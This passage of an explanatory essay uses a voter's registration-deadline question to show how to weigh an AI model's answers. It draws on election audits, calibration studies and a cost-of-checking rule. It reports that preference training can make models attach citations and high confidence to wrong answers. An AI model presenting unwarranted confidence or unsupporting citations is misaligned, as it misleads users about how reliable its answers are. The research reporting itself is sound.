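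She should start her record over if the assistant now gets its answers differently, for example because she has turned search on. She may also need to start over if she moves from a paid plan to a free one, at least until she has compared the two on her fixed set. The change may matter less for famous Ottoman dates, which both models probably know, so she can carry over more of her record there than for prices or deadlines.

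Because companies don't always announce updates, old checks should also lose weight with time. One simple rule is to halve their weight every six months, so that 40 checks from a year ago count as 10. The right rate depends on how often the assistant changes, which Ruth can only guess. If the assistant once gave her the correct deadline for a past election, that success stays in her record at reduced weight, but she has to look up the deadline for the next election.

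## Facts about one place, tested on voting rules

Ruth's registration deadline is also a local fact, true for her county but possibly wrong for the next one. Many states close registration a fixed number of days before an election, but towns and counties can hold local elections on different dates. If her state closes registration 30 days ahead and her county votes on May 4, her deadline is April 4. If the assistant finds a neighboring county's election date of May 18 instead, it may give her April 18, two weeks too late. It could also find the right election date but subtract another state's number of days.

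### Why the rule next door looks right

An assistant may have no information about an obscure clock tower, but it usually has plenty about a local rule, most of it concerning other places. Every state publishes instructions for voters in much the same words, and any of them can be wrong for people who live elsewhere. An assistant that gives Ruth the rule for another place may link to a genuine, current, official page, so she will catch the error only if she notices which place the page is about.

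An assistant can also give the common rule where a rare one applies. If 40 states had one rule and 10 had another, an assistant that gave everyone the common rule would be right for 80 percent of the states but always wrong for people in the other 10.

AI Democracy Projects (2024) had experts rate five chatbots' answers to election questions. PBS reported that four of the five wrongly said Nevada voters would be unable to register in the weeks before Election Day, though the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. Meta's Llama 2 invented a way for Californians to vote by text message, which no state allows. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate.

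Local information is also scattered. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, point out that much of it is in county newsletters, forum threads and municipal reports. Search engines cover these sources only partly, and a reader often has to combine several of them to get an answer.

### What assistants knew about American counties

To measure local knowledge, Gao and colleagues built a test of 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states. They drew 6,120 questions from official statistics, 4,000 from local discussion groups on Reddit and 4,662 from local news. For example, a model might have to identify which city program in Broomfield, Colorado, was at the contract stage in March 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search had the highest score on the non-numerical questions, at 56.8 percent. On numerical questions, no model scored above 15.5 percent.

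The numerical scores make the models look worse than they were, because an answer had to fall within 2 percent of the official figure. If the average commute in a county takes 24 minutes, an answer of 24.4 would be marked right and 25 wrong, though 25 is close enough for most purposes. Some questions also asked for figures that few residents could guess, such as the share of cropland that farmers fertilized in 2022.

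The study reports that web search raised Gemini's accuracy on the non-numerical questions by 13.6 points and lowered GPT's by 11.4. But the 13.6 points match the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score by only 4.3 points, from 52.5 percent.

GPT-4.1 did worse with search, falling from 47 to 35.6 percent. It left 7 percent of these questions unanswered when it could search and none when it couldn't, which explains only part of the drop. But on numerical questions, search raised its score from 6.2 to 15.5 percent. Perhaps a table of official statistics is easier to find by searching than the one forum thread that mentions a city program.

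The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor estimate of what Ruth's assistant can do now. Her question should also be easier than most of the test questions, because election offices are responsible for publishing their deadlines, while a city may never announce which of its programs has reached the contract stage.

### How often assistants got voting rules wrong

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested assistants on questions much closer to Ruth's. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group, and reported the results in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions about election controversies for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

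Seven analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official sources. They rated 71 percent of the English answers complete and accurate. Another 16 percent were essentially correct but left out something important, and 12 percent were outdated or inaccurate.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covered ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results. In the first round of testing, in September and October 2025, 6.9 percent of Google's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In the second, in January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors.

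The largest project, run for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, collected more than 150,000 answers from seven assistants about 63 close races. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. McQue (2026) then covered the findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

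| Audit | Assistants and places | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, fall 2025 | ChatGPT and Google's summaries, six states | Three basic ones | 6.9% and 8.2% with an error |
| States United, early 2026 | The same two, three states | About ten basic ones | No errors, but many incomplete answers |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models, ten states | 15 per state, some on complicated rules | 12% outdated or inaccurate, 29% with incomplete answers included |
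| Gardner, October 2026 | Seven assistants, places with close races | Popular Google searches | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |

Someone who saw only one row of this table could conclude that assistants never get voting rules wrong, or that nearly a third of their answers are flawed.

### What counts as an error

The failure rate in the June audit is 12 percent, or 29 percent if incomplete answers count as failures. De la Fuente and colleagues classed an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away at the polls. By that standard, leaving out a required step can do as much harm as stating a false one. But the lower figure is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a date the assistant gave is correct.

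The choice makes even more difference in a test by The Washington Post. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots addresses from every county in the United States and analyzed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides. The chatbots failed 48 percent of the time to name the congressional district for the address. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

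Out of 100 such guides, 48 would name no district, about 41 would name the right one and about 11 the wrong one. Wilkins calls the 48 percent an error rate, but a guide that leaves out the district hasn't misled anyone about it. Of the same 100 guides, 11 percent name a false district and 59 percent fail to provide the right one, while 22 percent of the districts named are false.

Failure rates are higher still when a test counts several kinds of fault together. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the election answers in Forum AI's test failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while 36 percent had a factual error. The combined figure is of little use to someone who only wants a date.

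Some factual errors also do more harm than others. Gardner reports that 13.9 percent of the October answers contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, while 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

Two outdated rules from the June audit differ in how much they could harm a voter. Arizona voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have time after the election to fix the problem. Most of the models gave the deadline as five business days, but for 2026 the law allowed five calendar days. For the November 3 election, that moved the last day from Tuesday the 10th to Sunday the 8th, so a voter who relied on the old rule could lose her vote. In Minnesota, models often answered that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter, although any adult citizen has qualified since 2024. A voter who believed this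 might waste an afternoon looking for a witness, but her ballot would still count.

In June, 36 percent of the English answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were incomplete or inaccurate. In October, Gardner reports, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three. The two figures are close, but only the June one includes incomplete answers, so Claude did considerably worse on the facts in October than the June figure would suggest.

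### Which places and which questions

De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states where assistants were likely to struggle, looking for recent changes to voting rules, pending lawsuits or laws, and a history of controversy. They therefore warn against treating their results as a national estimate. Even among these ten states, the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7 percent in Georgia to 28 percent in Ohio.

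The reasons also seem to differ between states. In Ohio, the best model gave complete and accurate answers 83 percent of the time and the worst 30 percent, so the right information was evidently available and some models used it much better than others. In Arizona, no model got above 70 percent, and the gap between best and worst was only 23 points. The researchers suspect that up-to-date information about Arizona was hard for any model to find. If so, switching assistants could help a voter in Ohio a lot, but a voter in Arizona might get the same outdated deadline from several assistants and take their agreement as confirmation.

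Errors were concentrated in particular questions too. Four of the 150 state-question combinations each produced 7 to 9 bad answers out of 12, counting both languages. Those four made up under 3 percent of the test but roughly a tenth of its outdated and inaccurate answers. They concerned rules that had recently changed or had many exceptions. One was whether an Ohio voter who missed the deadline for changing her address can still vote.

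States United mostly asked simpler questions, such as when a state holds its general election, which helps explain why its error rates were lower. Simpler questions don't fully explain the fall to zero, because the second round repeated all three questions from the first and added harder ones. But the researchers also dropped three of the six states, and both companies could have changed their systems between rounds. Some of the fall is probably real improvement, though the audit doesn't show how much.

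Zero errors in 402 answers is also weaker evidence than it seems. The 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the error rate below 1 percent, but at least 79 of the answers were lists of links, which make almost no claims that could be wrong. Google began replacing its written summaries with these lists partway through the second round. The other answers came from only about 30 distinct questions, asked repeatedly. Counting each question once raises the upper bound to about 10 percent. The true bound lies between these two figures, since an assistant can answer the same question differently on different days.

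In the same round, an incomplete list of real candidates didn't count as an error because it contained no false name, so an error rate of zero could leave out many incomplete answers. When researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT's list was incomplete 88.9 percent of the time. In Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and more could still enter, every written answer from either assistant missed at least one candidate.

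The quality of an answer also depends on how directly someone asks. Utah requires voters to write four digits from an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this requirement, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the exception. Ruth is better off asking for her deadline than asking how to vote in her county and looking for the deadline in the reply.

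### Which assistant, and how the testers reached it

In the June audit, the share of English answers that were complete and accurate varied widely between models:

| Model | Complete and accurate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

Each figure is based on 150 answers, so the margin of error is about 5 points for GPT-5.5 and about 8 for the last four. The audit therefore can't rank those four, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them and the top two.

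Error rates in the October sample varied at least as much. Gardner reports that Copilot was wrong or outdated on one voting question in four, and ChatGPT on one in ten. If all seven assistants answered the same number of questions, the four besides Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT must have had an average error rate of about 7 percent. Hardly any of the seven was close to the overall rate of 13.9 percent, so it would mislead most users about the assistant they have.

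OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of these findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Both companies have an interest in the matter, but they also know more than outside testers about how their products work. ChatGPT did better than Claude in both the October sample and the June audit, which used different questions and analysts. In October, Claude also made the kind of error Ruth fears when it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones for a congressional district in Michigan.

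The way testers reach an assistant can change what they measure. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through a developer interface. The models could search the web there, but may have lacked the background instructions and election safeguards in the companies' own apps. For example, States United notes that Claude shows people who ask about elections a banner directing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of local voting information. An audit that scores only the text of an answer would not count this banner, even though a voter who follows it may get the right date when Claude's answer was wrong.

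The June models also had no memory of earlier conversations, which a regular user's assistant might have. Researchers at MIT are studying how much this matters. Hsu covers their work in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, but the researchers say it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy.

The month matters because rules and products change before an election. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, to help them supply election information, and the June results may not fully reflect that help. But in October, Schaul and Duncan still found serious errors from both companies' assistants. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the wrong answers came from websites that seemed to have been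 written with AI.

### The same question in Spanish

Ruth's neighbor might ask the same assistant about the same deadline in Spanish. In the June audit, the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, with drops ranging from small for GPT-5.5 (89 to 82 percent) to much larger for Muse Spark (61 to 38 percent).

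About 64 percent of the overall drop came from answers that were correct but incomplete. The models left out deadlines, acceptable forms of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they can confirm the voter is eligible. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The share of outdated and inaccurate answers also rose, from 12 to 18 percent.

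Some of the trouble came from literal translation, which blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office. Spanish sources may also be harder to find. Gardner reports that only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. The assistants in that study also refused, returned an error or gave no reply to 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

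The gap almost disappeared on leading questions about fraud and other controversies. De la Fuente and colleagues found that models rejected the false or misleading claim 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. News outlets and fact-checkers had covered these claims heavily, unlike most states' rules for absentee ballots. Rejecting a false claim is also easier than listing every step a voter must take. Either difference could explain why language mattered so little, and the audit can't separate their effects.

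If Ruth's neighbor relied on her record, the neighbor would therefore overestimate how complete the assistant's answers are in Spanish, even for the same state and rules. A bilingual user should keep a separate record for each language, at least for local questions.

### Choosing a figure for Ruth's county

Each audit's result depends on the questions, places, products and dates it covers, so an assistant has no single accuracy rate on voting questions. Ruth can still use these audits to replace the 90 percent from her general record with a starting figure based on questions more like hers.

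She wants to know whether one date is correct, so she should use the figures for outdated and inaccurate answers and ignore those that include omissions. Across the English questions in June and the October sample, these figures suggest that a typical assistant is right about 87 percent of the time. If she knows which assistant she has, she should adjust her estimate. Based on the October data, she could expect ChatGPT to be right about 90 percent of the time and Claude about 67 percent, although either company may have updated its product since then.

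Most of the questions in these audits concerned statewide rules for a national election that thousands of journalists and officials were writing about. Neither figure comes from a test of county deadlines for local elections. A county election in an odd year gets far less coverage, so the assistant may do worse on it. De la Fuente and colleagues make a similar point about civic matters that attract less attention than elections.

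She can test this by asking the assistant for the deadlines in five other counties with local elections coming up and comparing each answer with the county's own page. If she starts at 87 percent and gives that figure the weight of ten answers, three right answers out of five would lower her estimate to (8.7 + 3)/15, or 78 percent, and five would raise it to 91 percent. Five answers are a small sample, but they would be the first in her record that resemble the question she wants to ask.

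## Signs of reliability in a single answer

Ruth can also look for clues in the answer itself, such as a link, a hedge or a percentage. She can ask the same assistant again or try a different one. Any of these could give her an indicator, which is an observable feature that tends to accompany correct answers.

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig imagines a simple community whose members need true beliefs and often have to get them from one another. Fred, who is up a tree, may see a tiger that someone on the ground can't. A good informant is within reach, willing to share what he believes, and likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes. The inquirer also has to recognize him by an indicator, a property that she can detect and that goes with being right, such as being up a tree. She can't check directly who is right about the tiger unless she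 already knows where it is. Craig thinks our concept of knowledge grew out of this need to pick out good informants.

Craig distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as the rings that reveal a tree's age. Whether an assistant is an informant or a mere source, Ruth is in the inquirer's position. She can't see whether the date is right, so she needs an observable sign that correlates with correct dates.

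### How much a sign is worth

A sign supports an answer only if it is more common among right answers than among wrong ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = share of right answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with the sign

To use it, Ruth expresses her starting estimate as odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Then

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

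Suppose she starts at 87 percent for the deadline, the figure she took from the voting audits. Her odds are 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. If a sign appears with 60 percent of right answers to such questions and 20 percent of wrong ones, its ratio is 3, and seeing it raises her odds to about 20 to 1, or 95 percent. The sign is missing from 40 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, so its absence has a ratio of one half and lowers her estimate to 77 percent.

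A sign with a ratio of 1 shouldn't change Ruth's estimate, and good spelling has a ratio close to 1. Like a success rate, a ratio applies to a particular reference class, so one measured on physics questions may not hold for deadlines. Ruth also can't simply multiply the ratios of two signs that tend to occur together. For example, a model that gives a high confidence may also be more likely to repeat its answer, so multiplying those ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

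### Stated confidence and hedging

The most direct approach is to ask the assistant how sure it is. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 questions about invented financial documents to leading models from six companies, three times each. Every answer had to include a confidence from 0 to 100. In the harder version of the test, the models had to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. The published counts for two of the models give these likelihood ratios for a stated confidence of 90 or more:

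| Model | Right answers at 90 or more | Wrong answers at 90 or more | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 76% | 39% | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 85% | 1.2 |

If an answer about a niche fact starts with a 50 percent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 90 or more would raise that to 66 percent for Fable 5 but only 54 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Low confidence was rarer but more useful. Fable 5 gave a confidence below 60 six times and was wrong five of those times. In the easier version, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, though 17 percent were wrong, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones (a ratio of exactly 1). These figures are rough because each row of the table is based on about 25 wrong answers and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.

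Other models differ just as much. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could work out, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence levels and was right more often when it reported higher confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly reported confidence near 25 percent, the chance of a lucky guess, or above 80 percent, and was badly overconfident. On a standard score for probability estimates, five of the 15 models did worse than guessing every answer with 25 percent confidence.

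An assistant's stated confidence can be far too high and still help show which answers are right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The model put its chance of success at 62 percent on average and solved 10 percent of the problems. The average would be the same if it had given 80 percent to every problem it solved and 60 percent to the rest, and its confidence would then have perfectly separated right solutions from wrong ones. The likelihood ratio depends on whether right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones, which can't be determined from the average.

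Assistants more often express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the accuracy of answers containing a given phrase changed from one set of questions to another, roughly in line with the model's overall accuracy. Even a good sign of reliability would show some of this variation. Suppose a model's right answers are twice as likely as its wrong ones to be unhedged. An unhedged answer is then right 95 percent of the time if the model's overall accuracy is 90 percent, but only 62 percent of the time if it is 45 percent. The study also found that the ranking of phrases by accuracy was inconsistent across question sets, which is a more serious problem for anyone trying to learn what "probably" means.

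Liu and Cohan (2026) examined 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* and found that much of the apparent consistency across tasks came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between the rankings of phrases on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when they left out unhedged sentences. They measured how often a model contradicted itself when asked again, not how often it was wrong. Still, Ruth would do better to notice whether an answer contains a hedge than to compare "probably" with "likely". A plain statement shouldn't reassure her much, since de la Fuente and colleagues found that assistants often gave definite answers about voting rules that were conditional or had recently changed.

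Calibrating a forecast may not change what people do with it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gave people forecasts of rain or loan repayment and asked how likely they were to cancel an outing or approve the loan. Calibrating the forecasts changed neither people's trust nor how closely their decisions followed the numbers. Decisions followed the numbers more closely when the calibrated forecasts were also made more extreme, for example by reporting a true chance of 80 percent as 90, because people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are.

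But the original forecasts in this experiment were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, so calibration could improve them only slightly, and participants could hardly have noticed the error in 20 trials. A gap like the one between 62 and 10 percent might well have changed their behavior. The exaggerated forecasts would also mislead anyone who took them literally.

### Citations

The page linked after a sentence in an AI answer often doesn't support that sentence. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected the AI summaries that Google showed for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 57 percent of the statements that cited them, with a range of roughly 45 to 69 percent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that only 11 percent of claims were inconsistent with the cited pages, but it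 used a different AI model to check the claims and, according to Agnoli and colleagues, simpler questions. Unsupported claims were 2.6 times as likely to be missing from the cited pages as to contradict them.

A claim should be more likely to be true when a source supports it, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that it is. The study examined conversations that 613 people had with four assistants. An AI judge rated the accuracy of ChatGPT's claims at 3.47 out of 5 when the citation next to the claim supported it, and at 2.84 when nothing in the search results did. Only 1 to 2 percent of links went to invented pages.

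In the health study, by contrast, summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate, and summaries without citations scored about as well as the rest, perhaps partly because Agnoli and colleagues scored whole summaries against lists of what physicians wanted to see. Omissions caused 89 percent of the accuracy points lost, and citations can't fix omissions. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an individual statement is more likely to be true when it is better supported.

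The voting audit also found no clear link between an assistant's citation habits and its accuracy. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most. Government sources made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and 38 percent of Gemini's. But only a third of the answers with no citations were complete, probably because the assistant hadn't searched. Missing citations may matter more for voting rules than for health because voting rules change more often.

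Ruth may also notice whether the assistant searched. A search can be a sign of a hard question even as it improves the answer. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, and GPT-5.3 searched for 14 percent of them. Its answers to those prompts scored 3.50 for accuracy with search and 2.81 when the researchers switched search off. Its answers to the other prompts scored higher, at 3.97, because it had searched mainly when it needed to.

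A link is therefore weak evidence for the deadline, but what Ruth finds when she opens it can be very strong evidence. A wrong date can easily come with a link to the county's website, but seldom with a link to a current county page that gives the same wrong date for the right election. This check takes longer when the source is a video, because a viewer may have to search through an hour of footage. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 claims lacked support in the video they cited.

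### The same answer when asked again

A chatbot gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so at least two were wrong. Inconsistent answers are a clear warning, but consistency is much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five openly available models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When a post-trained model had given a wrong answer a very high probability, the researchers asked it the same question ten more times. In 68 percent of these cases, the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Before post-training, variation between repeated answers was a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After post-training, it scored 0.51.

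Suppose an assistant repeats right answers 95 percent of the time and wrong ones 68 percent. Right answers are then 1.4 times as likely as wrong ones to be repeated, so repetition raises a 50 percent estimate that an answer is right to only 58 percent. Right answers are about one-sixth as likely to change, so a change lowers that estimate to about 14 percent. The 68 percent comes from especially confident errors, so repetition should be a somewhat better sign that an answer is right when all errors are counted.

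Ruth should repeat the question in a new conversation, because in the old one the assistant's first answer is part of the text it responds to. Asking it to reconsider is no substitute. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction and four other ways of catching confident errors without retraining the models. None removed more than about 8 percent of the errors while keeping nearly all the right answers, and repeated self-correction made some right answers wrong.

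### Agreement between assistants

If two assistants give Ruth the same date, she may feel that the second has confirmed the first. Goldman's paper on experts explains when it has. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. They are certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, however many followers there are. For Goldman, a second source adds support if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong, even if the two aren't completely independent.

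Assistants learn from much of the same text and may find the same web pages, so they can make the same mistakes without following one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

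In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without web search. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that such figures partly reflect how tempting a particular wrong answer is. This matters to researchers studying how similar the models are, but agreement on a wrong answer can mislead a user whatever its cause. If last year's deadline is a tempting wrong answer, for example, two assistants can both give it for separate reasons.

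Other tests also find that models share errors, to varying degrees. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Sánchez found a correlation of 0.43 in whether six newer models got the same questions right, but it fell to 0.21 under a revised grading method.

Suppose two assistants are each right 80 percent of the time. In the first case, their errors are unrelated, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong date 10 percent of the time. In the second case, one assistant is also wrong on 60 percent of the questions the other gets wrong, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong date 60 percent of the time.

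| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Second agrees when the first is right | 80% | 90% |
| Second agrees when the first is wrong | 2% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 40 | 2.5 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 99% | 91% |

With shared errors, about one agreed answer in eleven is wrong, compared with one in 160 without them. Disagreement is still informative, since it lowers the chance that the first assistant is right from 80 to 38 percent.

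A majority vote among models would have helped a user who didn't know which assistant was best on her subject. Manrique and colleagues report that the vote of all 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the average model. They conclude that voting doesn't help because the best single model was right 91 percent of the time, and a user who already had that model would indeed have done worse with the vote.

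### Declining to answer

An assistant's answers can be more credible if it sometimes says "I don't know." Suppose it declines 60 percent of the questions it would otherwise get wrong and 10 percent of those it would get right. It then answers 40 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second, so the fact that it answered has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 40, or 2.25. That raises a 50 percent estimate that the answer is right to 69 percent. If an assistant never declines, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change.

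A refusal doesn't always mean that the model lacks the answer. Most refusals in *ConfidenceBench* came on questions about the exact words of well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and most of those refusals were for copyright reasons. The Claude models and the newest Gemini models hardly ever refused, and expressed doubt through low confidence ratings instead. Refusals also depend on the instructions. No model refused in Sánchez's test, which required an answer every time.

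Ruth can test whether her assistant ever declines to answer by asking for the registration deadline of an election that doesn't exist. If it gives a date, she has little reason to be reassured that it also gave one for her own election. She would have to repeat the test after an update, because an assistant can quickly stop declining to answer, as happened with the chatbots NewsGuard tested.

### Signs that training can weaken

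Companies train assistants partly on which answers people prefer. If people like a sign of reliability whether or not the answer is right, this training can add the sign to wrong answers as well as right ones, and the sign's likelihood ratio will move towards 1.

Citations can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. In *Search Arena* (2025), users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations raised their preference almost as much as supporting ones. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that one citation made people trust an answer more, and that five had no greater effect. People trusted answers less when the citations were random, but a random page is easy to recognize as out of place, whereas many of the irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* were on related subjects.

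Huang and colleagues measured how post-training affected the probability a model assigns to its own answer. On about 22,000 factual questions, the number of wrong answers to which a model assigned at least 95 percent probability rose 10- to 35-fold. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but three models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors without it.

The number of confident right answers also rose, so the sign lost less value than these figures suggest. In Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest increase, confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768 and confident right answers from 1,885 to 5,140. The likelihood ratio of a high probability fell from about 44 to about 5. Across all five models, the ratios were between 22 and 44 before and between 4 and 10 after. A high probability became a much weaker sign, but it was still better than most of the signs Ruth can see, and she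 normally can't see these probabilities. The models were also much smaller than the leading assistants, which may behave differently.

Training can also make stated confidence a better sign of reliability if it rewards accuracy about confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to give confidence figures that match how often it is right. Before this training, 24 percent of the answers it gave with at least 70 percent confidence were right. Afterwards, 78 percent were. Ruth can't tell from a percentage on her screen whether her assistant was trained this way, so she would have to compare its figures with how often its answers are right.

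Ruth can read hedges, percentages, links and refusals without any help, but companies can train assistants to produce all of these. Repetition and agreement take a little more effort to check, and they can also become less informative. Post-training made errors more stable in Huang's models, and if Kim and colleagues are right, better assistants will share more of their remaining errors. Ruth can read the cited page in a minute or two without knowing anything about AI, and training an assistant can't change the date on the county's website.

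## How to decide whether to rely on an answer or check it

Ruth has a rough idea of how often assistants get voting rules wrong, but to decide whether to look up the deadline, she also needs to consider how bad a mistake would be for her and how much trouble it is to check. Depending on these, she can sensibly act on some answers that have a 12 percent chance of being wrong and should check others that have a 1 percent chance.

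### A rule and two cases

If a check is sure to catch any error, Ruth should check when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

Comparing the effort of checking with the harm from a wrong answer requires a common unit, and minutes work well. To put a value on her vote, Ruth can ask how much time she would give up to keep it. Suppose she would give up five hours, or 300 minutes.

Suppose she also asks how many grams of flour are in a cup. If the answer is wrong, she will spend five minutes rescuing the dough. Her record of the assistant's cooking answers suggests an error rate of about 5 percent for such questions. For the deadline, she uses the 12 percent error rate from the June voting audit. She could look up either answer in two minutes.

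| | Flour conversion | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 5% | 12% |
| Cost of an error | 5 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Average loss if she relies on the answer | 15 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Cost of checking | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decision | Rely | Check |
| Error rate above which checking pays | 40% | 0.67% |

These figures are guesses, but the decisions would be the same even if the guesses were far off. Checking the flour would be worthwhile only if the assistant got more than two in five conversions wrong. Relying on the deadline without checking it would make sense only if Ruth valued her vote at less than 17 minutes of her time, or if the error rate were below 0.67 percent. Even if the assistant got only one deadline in a hundred wrong, relying on it would lose her the equivalent of three minutes on average, which is longer than the check takes.

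Her own record can't show that the error rate is that low. By the 3/*n* rule, she would need about 450 correct answers about deadlines and no wrong ones. At five checks a week, that would take more than a year and a half, even if she asked about nothing else. The company would probably have changed the model by then. Even by Laplace's rule, she would need about 150.

### What a check is worth

Checking an answer is useful only if the result could change what Ruth does. If she will register tonight regardless of the deadline, she gains nothing by confirming the date first. Registering early is also the simplest way to make a wrong date harmless.

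Language models often pay for checks that cost more than they save. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them. In one of those, the test cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it.

A check may also miss errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) allows for this in its model of people who hand work to an AI. A quick look catches the obvious errors, while deeper checks, such as redoing the work or consulting an expert, take more and more effort. If a check catches only some errors, Ruth should multiply the left side of her rule by the share it catches. Suppose that asking the assistant again takes half a minute and exposes a third of its wrong deadlines. This would save her 12 minutes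 on average, so it is better than not checking. But it would leave 24 minutes of expected loss, so she would still need to open the county's page and might as well start there.

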